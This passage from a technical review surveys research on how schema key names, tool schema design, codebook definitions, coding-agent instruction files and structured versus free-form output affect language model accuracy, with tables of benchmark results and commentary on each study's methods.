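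The same technique works in function calling. *Think-Augmented Function Calling* (2026) adds an input named `think` to each function. The model writes its reasoning there before it fills in the real inputs, and the application ignores the text when it runs the function.

### Rewording a key under constrained decoding

In Le's experiment with the key `steps`, seven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters solved maths problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and Math500, a harder collection. Constrained decoding forced every answer into a JSON object with one field for reasoning and one for the final answer. The reasoning field was named either `steps` or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

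The key appears in two places, the copy of the schema in the prompt and the schema that the software enforces. Le varied them separately, which gives four conditions. These are the results for two of the models on GSM8K, in percent:

| Condition | Key in the prompt | Key forced into the output | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | `steps` | `steps` | 81.27 | 60.50 |
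| Key only | `steps` | the sentence | 89.08 | 48.45 |
| Prompt only | the sentence | `steps` | 84.15 | 63.46 |
| Both | the sentence | the sentence | 88.10 | 68.46 |

Despite its name, the "prompt only" condition also had a schema that the software enforced. The model read the sentence in the prompt but had to write `steps`.

Forcing the sentence into the output raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 7.8 points and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 12.1, both well outside the margin of error. The key-only change raised GSM8K accuracy for five of the seven models and lowered it for the other two.

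Le also calculates an interaction term, which measures whether the two changes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. For Llama-3.2-3B:

```
interaction = both - prompt only - key only + none
            = 68.46 - 63.46 - 48.45 + 60.50
            = 17.05
```

If the effects added up, the model would have lost 12.05 points from the key and gained 2.96 from the prompt, scoring 51.41%. It scored 68.46%, about 17 points higher. For Qwen2.5-7B the interaction was about -3.9 points, so the second copy of the instruction was partly redundant.

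Le interprets the mixed results as a sign that models differ in how they respond to instructions in keys. A mismatch between the prompt and the key may instead explain the lower scores. In the key-only condition, the prompt describes a field named `steps`, but a long sentence appears in its place. Llama-3.2-3B did better with the sentence in both the prompt and the key than without it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed the same pattern on Math500, scoring 41.8% without the sentence, 24.0% with it only in the key, and 47.4% with it in both. Le could have separated the two explanations by forcing in a neutral key that the prompt didn't mention.

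Developers normally use one schema for both purposes, so the useful comparison for them is between "none" and "both". With the sentence in both places, six of the seven models gained 3 to 14 points on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-3B lost 2. On Math500, six of the seven models also improved, but each by less than 6 points, and many of Le's Math500 results are too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

These figures come from runs that always picked the most likely token. Le repeated the experiment three times with random sampling at a temperature of 0.8. The key-only effects for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B hardly changed on GSM8K. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a gain of 6.4 points became a loss of 13.4. A key that improves results at one temperature may therefore worsen them at another.

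The experiment covers one pair of keys, two sets of maths problems and fairly small, older models, so it doesn't show which key names are best in general. The alternative key is also unusual, since few developers would use a whole sentence as a field name.

### Names and structure in tool schemas

Tool schemas offer a more realistic test of names. Small models often call nonexistent tools with plausible names, apparently because those names were common in their training data. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, fixed this by renaming the tools. They asked the model 32 times to name each tool from its description, then chose the suggestion that closely resembled the most others, on the theory that a model repeats names that are familiar from training.

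With the new names, Llama-3.1-8B picked the right tool 68.6% of the time on one benchmark, up from 58.1%. On a test of recognising when no tool fits the request, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 43.6% to 60.6%. Calls to nonexistent tools fell by 80%. A few scores got worse, such as Qwen2.5-3B's on tasks that need several tools. Names chosen by two software engineers also helped in most cases, so part of the benefit may come from clearer names rather than the model's familiarity with them.

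Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, compared changes in wording with changes in structure. They rewrote a set of 168 operations in up to 31 ways and checked by computer that each version could carry out the same actions. Eleven models then attempted the same 2,748 tasks. The results for Qwen3-4B show the general pattern among the open-weight models:

| Change to the tool schema | Tasks completed |
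| --- | --- |
| None | 77% |
| Descriptions removed | 78% |
| Arguments in a different order | 78% |
| Group name added to each tool name | 70% |
| All tools in a domain merged into one | 36% |
| Each action split into opening, filling in and committing a transaction | 28% |
| Argument names hidden until the model asks for them | 7% |

Removing the descriptions did not hurt performance here, though the definitions mattered a lot in Lin's test. This is probably because Liu and colleagues kept the tool names, and names such as `modify_order` already show most of what a tool does. When they replaced the names with meaningless ones, only the smallest Qwen2.5 model performed worse. A model can probably work from either a clear name or a clear description, but Lin's labels were nonsense, so only the definitions gave their meaning.

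That result seems to conflict with the large gains Lee and Song got from renaming. But Lee and Song used small models, and Liu and colleagues told a model when a call was invalid and let it try again, which would correct many wrong names. Renaming can also hurt stronger models. GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, the two commercial models in the study, had some of their weakest results when each tool's name included its group's name. Their success rates varied by 32 points across equivalent schemas.

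Adding one sentence to the prompt recovered some of the performance lost to the structural changes. When Liu and colleagues explained how to use the hidden argument names, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 7% to 52%. A similar sentence for the merged tools raised it from 36% to 64%, but adding one for transactions barely helped.

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) examined data extraction from hospital discharge summaries. For fields with many categories, the choice of model size changed the output more than the prompt's phrasing did, but phrasing still affected the secondary tags. The study measures how much the output changes, not which version is more accurate.

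Since the effects depend on the model and the task, a developer has to test candidate schemas on both. Liu and colleagues looked for a way to do this without a full evaluation. Short artificial instructions, written from the schema alone, poorly predicted which versions would be hard for a model. Their rank correlation with the full results was at most 0.57, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Using about 100 real tasks per schema raised the correlation to 0.81.

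## Trials with and without a written task definition

The models needed the definitions because Lin's labels were nonsense. Most real labels mean something, so a model may already know much of what a definition contains. Researchers measure what the definition adds by removing, shortening or expanding it and comparing the results.

### Codebooks for sorting messages

In the largest of these trials, reported in *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) took three codebooks that economists had written for human coders and split each into parts. The instructions define the categories, the context describes the game the participants played, the theory explains the ideas behind the categories, and the worked examples pair sample messages with their labels.

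One codebook is for separating promises from empty talk in the chat of a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pot. The other two are for judging how deeply players reason about their opponents, based on messages from a voting game and a set of coordination games. They use a scale that economists call level-k. A level-0 player ignores what the others might be thinking, a level-1 player responds to level-0 opponents, and so on.

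Four models sorted the texts: GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two open-weight Qwen 3.5 models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. There were 1,494 statements from the public goods game, 493 messages from the voting game and 851 from the coordination games. Çelebi and Penczynski kept only items on which two human coders had independently agreed, so the scores cover the clearer cases. They counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the coders' label.

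The instructions appeared either in full or as a single sentence. The context and the theory each appeared in full, in one of two shortened versions, or not at all. Testing every combination took 32 prompts for each strategy task and 8 for promises, whose codebook has no theory. Including further experiments on examples, formatting and reasoning, the study used about 703,000 requests. Every prompt asked for the same JSON output, so the answer format can't explain the differences.

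These are GPT 5.4's accuracies in percent, with its reasoning setting off. The second row adds the reported gain from examples to the first.

| What the prompt contained | Promises | Strategy, voting game | Strategy, coordination games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sentence instruction | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One-sentence instruction and examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full instructions, context and theory | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
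| The full text and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

The written definitions added more than 30 points on both strategy tasks and almost nothing on promises. Çelebi and Penczynski's explanation is that promises appear throughout the models' training data, while level-k reasoning is a technical idea that the models have to learn from the prompt.

That can't be the whole explanation, because 21 examples raised GPT 5.4's accuracy on promises by almost 17 points. The examples evidently gave the model information that the written definitions did not, most likely about where these coders drew the line between a promise and empty talk. The definitions may even have suggested a different line, since GPT 5.4 with high reasoning effort scored about 83% on promises from the one-sentence instruction and 73% from the full text.

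Examples and definitions could partly substitute for each other. In the voting game, 13 examples alone did as well as the full codebook. In the coordination games, where the codebook has only five examples for six levels, the definitions still added about 12 points.

When the prompt had only a one-sentence instruction for the voting game, adding the theory helped considerably, while adding the context helped little or did harm unless the theory was included too. When the prompt had the full instructions, neither made much difference to the two larger models. The smaller models did best with full instructions and little or no context.

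Extra reasoning was a poor substitute for a written definition. On the voting game, high reasoning effort lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy from 47% to about 36% with the one-sentence instruction and made no significant difference with the full text. On the coordination games, high effort raised the one-sentence score by about 20 points, but using the full text instead raised it by 31.

GPT 5.4 reached 82–88% agreement with human coders using the codebooks. The other three models scored between 68% and 87% with the full codebook and examples. The study's headline result incorrectly gives GPT 5.4's range for all four models.

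Expanding an already complete codebook by 50–275% also had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, and neither did adding irrelevant material of the same length. However, the conditions were favourable because the players wrote about a narrow subject and the researchers could describe the games completely. Çelebi and Penczynski point out that codebooks elsewhere in the social sciences often have short definitions and overlapping categories, so expanding those might help more.

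### Definitions for extracting data

In extraction tasks, where a model has to find particular kinds of things in a text, a familiar label can be misleading. One well-known news dataset counts pronouns as persons and another does not. A model given only the label "person" can't determine which rule applies.

In 2023, language models had trouble using written task definitions in their prompts. In *GoLLIE*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) cite F1 scores of around 20 out of 100 for GPT-3.5 on texts about music and politics, with definitions in the prompt. They therefore trained a model to follow annotation guidelines, the rules that human annotators receive. For comparison, they trained the same base model, Code-LLaMA, on the same data with only the label names.

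The guidelines raised the average F1 from 42.3 to 55.3 on datasets that neither model had trained on. On datasets from the training collection, the model with guidelines scored 73.0 and the one without scored 73.3. Both models had already learned the conventions from thousands of labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar pattern in dialogue systems, where clear descriptions mattered most for unfamiliar services.

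Results for individual labels show where the model lacked information without the guidelines. With them, F1 for "trailer" rose from 0 to 76.4 in a dataset of questions about films. F1 for "task" rose from 2.7 to 63.9 in a dataset about AI research, where the label means a research problem. The guidelines did less for "miscellaneous", whose definition only says that it covers whatever the other labels leave out. Its F1 rose from 1.1 to 5.2 in the AI dataset and from 3.7 to 30.8 in one about literature. Even with the guidelines, the model kept labelling scientists as "person" and political parties as "organisation", as it had learned to do in training.

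Part of the benefit came from the sample phrases in the guidelines. When Sainz and colleagues removed them and kept the definitions, the average score fell from 55.3 to 49.9.

Later models can use definitions without such training. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (Belfadel, Gagnant and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 80 incident reports from France's electricity grid operator. One prompt named the kinds of entity and relation to extract, and a richer one also defined them. The annotation scheme had 16 kinds of entity, such as substations and voltage levels, and 21 kinds of relation between them.

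With definitions, the F1 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma3 rose from 0.42 to 0.57 for entities and from 0.51 to 0.70 for relations. The other two models also improved. The relation definitions included the entity types that each relation connects, so some of that gain may come from ruling out impossible pairs. The dataset is small and private, which makes the result hard to check.

#### Checking PARSE's 64.7%

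*PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon, reports a much larger figure. In its system, a language model first rewrites the schema, adding descriptions and rules and rearranging the fields. During extraction, other software then checks each answer for missing fields, values that don't appear in the source and broken rules, and sends any errors back to the model for another attempt.

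Shrimal and colleagues report an improvement of up to 64.7% in extraction accuracy, which readers could easily take for the benefit of a better schema. Their results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWDE, a benchmark of web pages, show otherwise:

| | Original schema | Rewritten schema |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without checks and retries | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| With checks and retries | 89.2% | 93.1% |

Adding checks and retries to the original schema alone raised the result from 24.5% to 89.2%, a gain of 64.7 percentage points. Rewriting the schema added 6.9 points without the checks and 3.9 with them.

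Without the checks, rewriting the schemas produced a smaller gain, but it helped all five models on all three datasets, by between 0.8 and 7.8 points. Better descriptions account for only part of this gain, since they made up 34% of the changes to the schemas, while rearranging the structure made up 55%.

A rewritten schema can supply details that a model could not infer from knowledge about cars, such as which form of a car's name a benchmark counts as correct. In one example, a page's title reads "2010 Subaru Legacy 2.5 i 4dr Sedan", and the correct answer is "2010 Subaru Legacy". The original schema defines the field only as a string called `model`, and the baseline system returned the whole title. The rewritten schema describes the field as the full name with year, make and model, and adds a pattern that allows no full stops, which rules out "2.5".

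The rewriting process began with sample texts and their correct answers, so it could pick up such conventions. A developer without labelled samples might gain less. The example also doesn't explain the larger gain. The full title appears on the page and breaks no rule in the original schema, so the three checks should have accepted it.

#### Adding a schema in stages

PARSE changes several parts of a schema at once. EHS-Data-Standards' *Ablation Levels* describes a way to separate them, using SOMA, a schema for data about biological assays. The same model extracts data from the same scientific paper with four prompts:

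1. no schema
2. the names and descriptions of the classes, such as "protocol" and "measurement"
3. the same, plus each class's fields and their types
4. the same, plus the allowed values of every enum

The prompts grow from about 18,700 tokens to 21,700, and the paper itself makes up most of each prompt. Comparing neighbouring levels would show what each addition contributes. The project's documentation contains a prediction that consistency will rise from "low" to "highest", but no measured scores.

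A trial of this kind would need careful scoring at the fourth and last level. The enum contains `RNA_sequencing`, so a model that wrote "RNA-seq" at the third level would probably switch to the official spelling. An exact-match score would count that as an improvement, even though the model had identified the method correctly both times.

### Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands. Many developers write an instruction file for the agent, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with a project overview, test commands and style rules. More than 60,000 public projects have one. Unlike a codebook, the file has to serve every task in the project, from fixing a typo to adding a feature.

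In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents solve real programming tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark built from well-known projects that had no instruction files. They also built CTXBench, a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file.

Each agent attempted each task once with no file and once with a file that the agent's own software had generated. On CTXBench, it also made an attempt with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the finished code passed all the tests. The table shows the percentage solved, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points:

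| Agent and model | SWE-bench, no file | SWE-bench, generated | CTXBench, no file | CTXBench, generated | CTXBench, developers' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

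Compared with having no file, generated files lowered success on average by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on CTXBench, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21). The difference between the developers' files and the generated ones was significant, with the developers' files ahead by about 4 points (p = 0.038).

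The effect on costs was clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on CTXBench, and the developers' files raised it by 19%. The agents searched and read more files and ran more tests. The GPT models also used more reasoning tokens.

Agents also followed specific advice. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The overviews were less useful, since agents that had one took at least as many steps as agents without one to reach the code they needed to change.

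#### A smaller trial with equivalence tests

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models on tasks from three Python projects. The agents had no instruction file, the whole file in the prompt, or wiki pages to consult as needed. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times in each condition, which gave 288 usable runs. In two of the projects, the wiki was at least ten times as long as the instruction file, so the wiki condition changed the information available to the agents as well as how they received it.

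| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| File in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so Khatri also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. In these tests, the effect of the files was below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex.

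These limits are less certain than they look, and Khatri calls them descriptive. Most tasks passed every time or failed every time, whatever the condition, so they contributed differences of zero and made the estimate look precise. In simulations, a trial of this size detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. On four tasks that were moderately difficult for Codex, it passed 58% of runs without a file and 42% in each of the other conditions, a difference of only two runs out of 12.

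Here too, a file changed how an agent worked. One project's file includes a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with it and 1.7 times with the wiki, which for this project held the same text. The time per attempt fell by about a quarter. Khatri treats this result as exploratory because it comes from five tasks and an analysis planned after the results were in.

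The two trials suggest that a file's effect on cost depends on what it recommends. A warning about slow tests saves time, while general advice to test thoroughly adds time. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the testing sections from the generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 16% on SWE-bench and 21% on CTXBench, with no significant change in success.

### Following a definition without benefiting from it

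The agents generally did what the files recommended, so disobedience can't explain the flat success rates. One likely reason is that the files repeated what the agents could find for themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the projects' other documentation and example code, then rerunning every agent except Claude Code. The agents then did better with generated files than with none, by 2.7% on average. They also did better with generated files than with those the developers had written.

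A file may also make little difference because few failures come from missing information. Suppose an agent fails 40 tasks out of 100, but only two of those failures come from lacking information in the file. The file can then raise the agent's success rate by at most two points, which a trial with a standard error of four points would almost certainly miss. If following the file also leads the agent to run slow or unnecessary tests, the cost will rise on all 100 tasks.

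Khatri's examination of near misses fits this account. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built a whole optimisation step but introduced a bug. Khatri reran two near misses in all three conditions with both agents, and neither the file nor the wiki improved the results. He concludes that agents fail because they lack skill, not knowledge about the project.

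The token example is harder to classify. An instruction to refresh the token before it expired might well have fixed the error, but that instruction belongs in the description of the task rather than in a general guide to the project.

Gloaguen and colleagues found some evidence that better task descriptions help. As a check on their method, they had a language model rewrite SWE-bench's task descriptions to state the problem and the expected behaviour precisely. Without any instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that rewrote the descriptions had access to the correct solution, so it may have included hints despite being told not to reveal it. Still, these gains are several times larger than any gain from the instruction files.

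A definition can also be wrong. The guidelines for one of the GoLLIE datasets include years under the label "time", but the dataset's annotators had not labelled years. The model followed the guidelines and scored an F1 of 3.5 as a result.

An instruction file in a software project becomes wrong when the code changes and nobody updates the file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects with this problem. For example, a file might require `print` for status messages when all the existing code uses a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

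The agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu repeated the experiment with one sentence added to the user's own settings, an instruction to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4% to 91%, Codex stopped rewriting old code, and every run passed its tests. The agents had already been able to read both conventions but had no rule for choosing between them.

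The rule suited these projects because the file was always the outdated source. If a team had written a new convention into the file before changing the code, the same rule would lead an agent to keep following the old convention.

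## Comparisons of structured and free-form answers

A schema can give a model useful information, but it also makes the model answer in an unusual form. Since 2024, researchers have argued about whether this makes the answers less accurate.

### The first large comparison

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models, all now long out of date: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Three of their tests required reasoning. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems that Le also used. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names. In Shuffled Objects, it works out where things end up after a series of swaps. Four other tests were classification tasks, such as DDXPlus, in which the model picks one of 49 diseases to fit a patient's profile.

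The models answered under four levels of restriction, from loosest to strictest:

1. prose only
2. prose, which a second request then converted into the required format
3. a prompt-only schema in JSON, XML or YAML
4. JSON mode

The schemas had just two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over several wordings of the prompt. Tam and colleagues gave no JSON mode results for two of the models.

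| Model | GSM8K, prose | GSM8K, JSON schema in prompt | GSM8K, JSON mode | DDXPlus, prose | DDXPlus, JSON schema in prompt | DDXPlus, JSON mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | – | 33.8 | 52.0 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |
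| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | – | 22.9 | 53.0 | – |

With a JSON schema in the prompt, three models lost more than 25 points on maths and the other two lost very little. All five improved on diagnosis, which is a classification task. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps with classification because it narrows the possible answers, but results on the other classification tasks were mixed.

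Some of the accuracy lost in structured formats had little to do with reasoning ability. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response on the Last Letter task and scored 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in prose.

Broken JSON was another cause of the lower scores. Tam and colleagues argue that it wasn't the main one, because Llama 3 fell from 70% to 28% on Last Letter although only 0.15% of its JSON was unreadable. But on GSM8K, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON and 23% of Llama 3's was unreadable, which could explain most of both models' losses there. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying a schema, Claude 3 Haiku's score rose back to 87%.

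### Replies from Kurt and Castillo

The company .txt, which sells software for structured generation, published Kurt's rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, on 20 November 2024. Kurt complained that the prompts were unequal. The prose prompt for Last Letter spelled out the expected format. A JSON mode prompt for the same task gave Llama 3 the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or show a schema.

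Kurt also objected to the scoring, because Tam and colleagues had used a second language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the final answer in each response. He rescored one set of their recorded prose answers to Last Letter. The score was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns he wrote. The strict pattern missed answers such as "e-S-S-E", which Claude had accepted. These results show that scores for prose depend heavily on the scoring method, but not that Claude had inflated them, since Kurt's own patterns gave a higher score.

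He then reran the three reasoning tests on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and constrained decoding scored slightly higher on all of them. However, his unconstrained prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter also asked for JSON, so on those tasks he measured the effect of enforcing a format, not the effect of asking for one.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed this and repeated the tests with unconstrained prompts that asked for ordinary text. These are both sets of results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

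| Task | Kurt, unconstrained | Kurt, constrained | Castillo, unconstrained | Castillo, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 79.5 |
| Last Letter | 73.3 | 77.3 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled Objects | 40.7 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 43.9 |

Kurt's conclusion held up for this model, but the differences are small. Last Letter has 150 questions, so a gain of four points is six more correct answers.

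Castillo got a different result with GPT-4o-mini. On GSM8K and Last Letter, prose and strict schema mode were within 1.5 points of each other. On Shuffled Objects, accuracy fell from 95.1% in prose to 89.8% with the strict schema. When he added three worked examples to the prompt, prose scored 92.7% and the strict schema only 65.9%. He couldn't close the gap by adjusting the prompts. The gap grew from 5 points to 27 with the added examples, so the format's effect on accuracy is clearly not fixed.

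*The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* reports tests of Gemini 1.5 Flash. With a workaround for the API's alphabetical sorting of keys, the model scored 93% on GSM8K with an enforced schema, compared with the 48% that Tam and colleagues had measured. On Shuffled Objects, however, it scored 97.2% in prose, 92.3% with a schema in the prompt and 86.2% with an enforced schema. The enforced version also moved the schema out of the prompt and into the API's settings, so enforcement may not have caused the further drop.

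Results from later studies were just as mixed. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On questions about a passage of text, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 81.1% to 73.7% with constrained decoding. But the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no training in following instructions, rose from 42.5% to 59.6%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions mostly changed little, although two instruction-trained models lost 12 to 13 points on one test.

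Schall and de Melo chose the best prompt separately for each condition, so some of these differences may be due to the prompts rather than the decoder. Their scoring also favoured prose, because they counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format* (2026) used causal analysis on GPT-4o's results and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) found that unstructured reasoning did up to 18.9% better than JSON, in relative terms, on a set of hard maths problems.

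### Separating the prompt from the decoder

Most of these comparisons changed the format request, the schema, the examples and the enforcement at the same time. Lee and colleagues designed *The Format Tax* to separate the effects of these changes. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models available only through an API.

The models answered 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). Some also did 500 writing tasks, which another language model graded. On the three reasoning tests, each model answered in prose, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The structured formats included a section before the answer where the models could work through the problem.

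Four letters describe each condition:

- **G**: the prompt shows the format's grammar or schema.
- **E**: the prompt includes two examples in the required format.
- **T**: the prompt describes the task, as it always does.
- **C**: constrained decoding is on.

A dot means that the part is missing. The free-form baseline is therefore `··T·`. In `GET·` the prompt explains the format fully but nothing enforces it, and in `GETC` the software enforces it too. This splits the format cost in two:

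```
prompt cost  = accuracy(··T·) - accuracy(GET·)
decoder cost = accuracy(GET·) - accuracy(GETC)
```

Qwen3-32B scored 84.4% on MATH-500 when it answered in prose. Asking for JSON in the prompt lowered the score by 5.3 points to 79.1%, and also enforcing JSON in the decoder lowered it by another 4.5 points to 74.6%.

Lee and colleagues left out `··TC`, because enforcing a format that the prompt didn't describe produced incoherent output. llama.cpp works this way by default.

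In one study, researchers gave credit for a correct answer even if its format was broken, so that the scores would measure reasoning rather than compliance with the format. Their first scoring program often missed correct maths answers inside structured outputs, for instance when a model wrote "10%" and the expected answer was "10". When they used a language model as the judge instead, the average drop in MATH-500 scores with structured output shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent drop had been a scoring error.

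#### Results for the ten models

The table shows each model's average free-form accuracy on the three reasoning tests and the change in percentage points when the model had to use a format. The models' built-in reasoning settings were off or at their lowest.

| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | -5.8 | -8.0 |
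| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | -6.6 | -8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | -0.9 | -2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | -3.5 | -6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | -3.4 | -4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | -4.9 | -4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano (closed) | 61.9 | -5.2 | -8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8 | +2.5 | -15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

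All six open models lost accuracy on average. To see how consistent the losses were, Lee and colleagues tested each combination of open model, task and format, with and without enforcement. Accuracy was significantly worse than in prose in 72 of the 144 comparisons and significantly better in 4. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, roughly half of them gains, so the four gains are weak evidence that a format ever helped these models.

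The losses were most consistent in maths, where results were significantly worse in 40 of 48 comparisons. The figure was 26 of 48 for the logic puzzles and 6 of 48 for the science questions. However, there were fewer science questions, which also made losses harder to detect. No format was consistently the worst.

Lee and colleagues also found a loss in writing quality, though they tested only LaTeX for this task. Qwen3-8B's quality score fell by 13.7 points from 51.5. The judge might have disliked the LaTeX commands themselves, so they removed the commands and had the plain text judged again, but the loss was still 10.1 points.

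#### How much of the loss comes from the prompt

Asking the open models for a format lowered their scores on the reasoning tests by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the prompt alone, and in the other three it appeared only with constrained decoding.

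Those counts sometimes understate the decoder's effect, because a combination that is already significantly worse can get much worse without changing the count. For JSON on MATH-500, the six open models lost an average of 6.6 points without enforcement and 11.0 with it. SmolLM3-3B's loss rose from 11.9 points to 22.8.

The drop in score from the prompt also can't be attributed only to the words "answer in JSON", because the `GET·` prompt is longer than the baseline and contains two examples. Separating these influences requires prompts of matched length. The drop wasn't due to a lack of explanation, since Qwen3-32B still lost 5.3 points on MATH-500 in JSON when the prompt included both the schema and the examples. It lost 6.4 points with only the schema and 8.8 with only the examples.

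Developers may find enforcement well worth the small average loss in accuracy. It raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, counting correct answers in broken formats. Software that rejects invalid output would have discarded almost half of the answers produced without enforcement, whether or not they were correct.

This also explains why Nguyen and colleagues, who tested eleven open models, found that constrained decoding consistently improved results when the prompt and required format stayed the same. As in their theorem, only answers in the required format could count as correct, and some of their constraints also narrowed the possible answers, for instance to exactly four letters. Like Lee and colleagues, they attribute the gap between JSON and prose mainly to the prompt.

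Their results also show that the gap between prose and JSON scores can be unstable. On Last Letter, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 85.9% in prose and 77% in constrained JSON. But the JSON scores came from only three wordings of the task and had a standard deviation of 27 points, compared with about 1 point in prose, so one bad wording could account for the whole difference. Qwen3-8B scored higher in JSON (78.4%) than in prose (63.8%).

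### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If reasoning and formatting interfere with each other, a developer can separate them with the two-pass method. The first request doesn't mention a format, and the model answers in prose. The second request includes that answer and asks the model to put it in the required format. Tam and colleagues tested this method in 2024, and most of their models scored almost the same as when they answered in prose.

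Lee and colleagues tested the method on all six open models. It significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points over answering directly in the format. The table shows the difference from free-form accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over the four formats. The last column compares structured and free-form answers with built-in reasoning turned on for both.

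| Model | One pass | Two passes | One pass, reasoning setting on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | -7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | -8 | -1 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | -5 | +3 | -2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | -7 | +1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | -10 | 0 | -3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | -6 | +1 | 0 |

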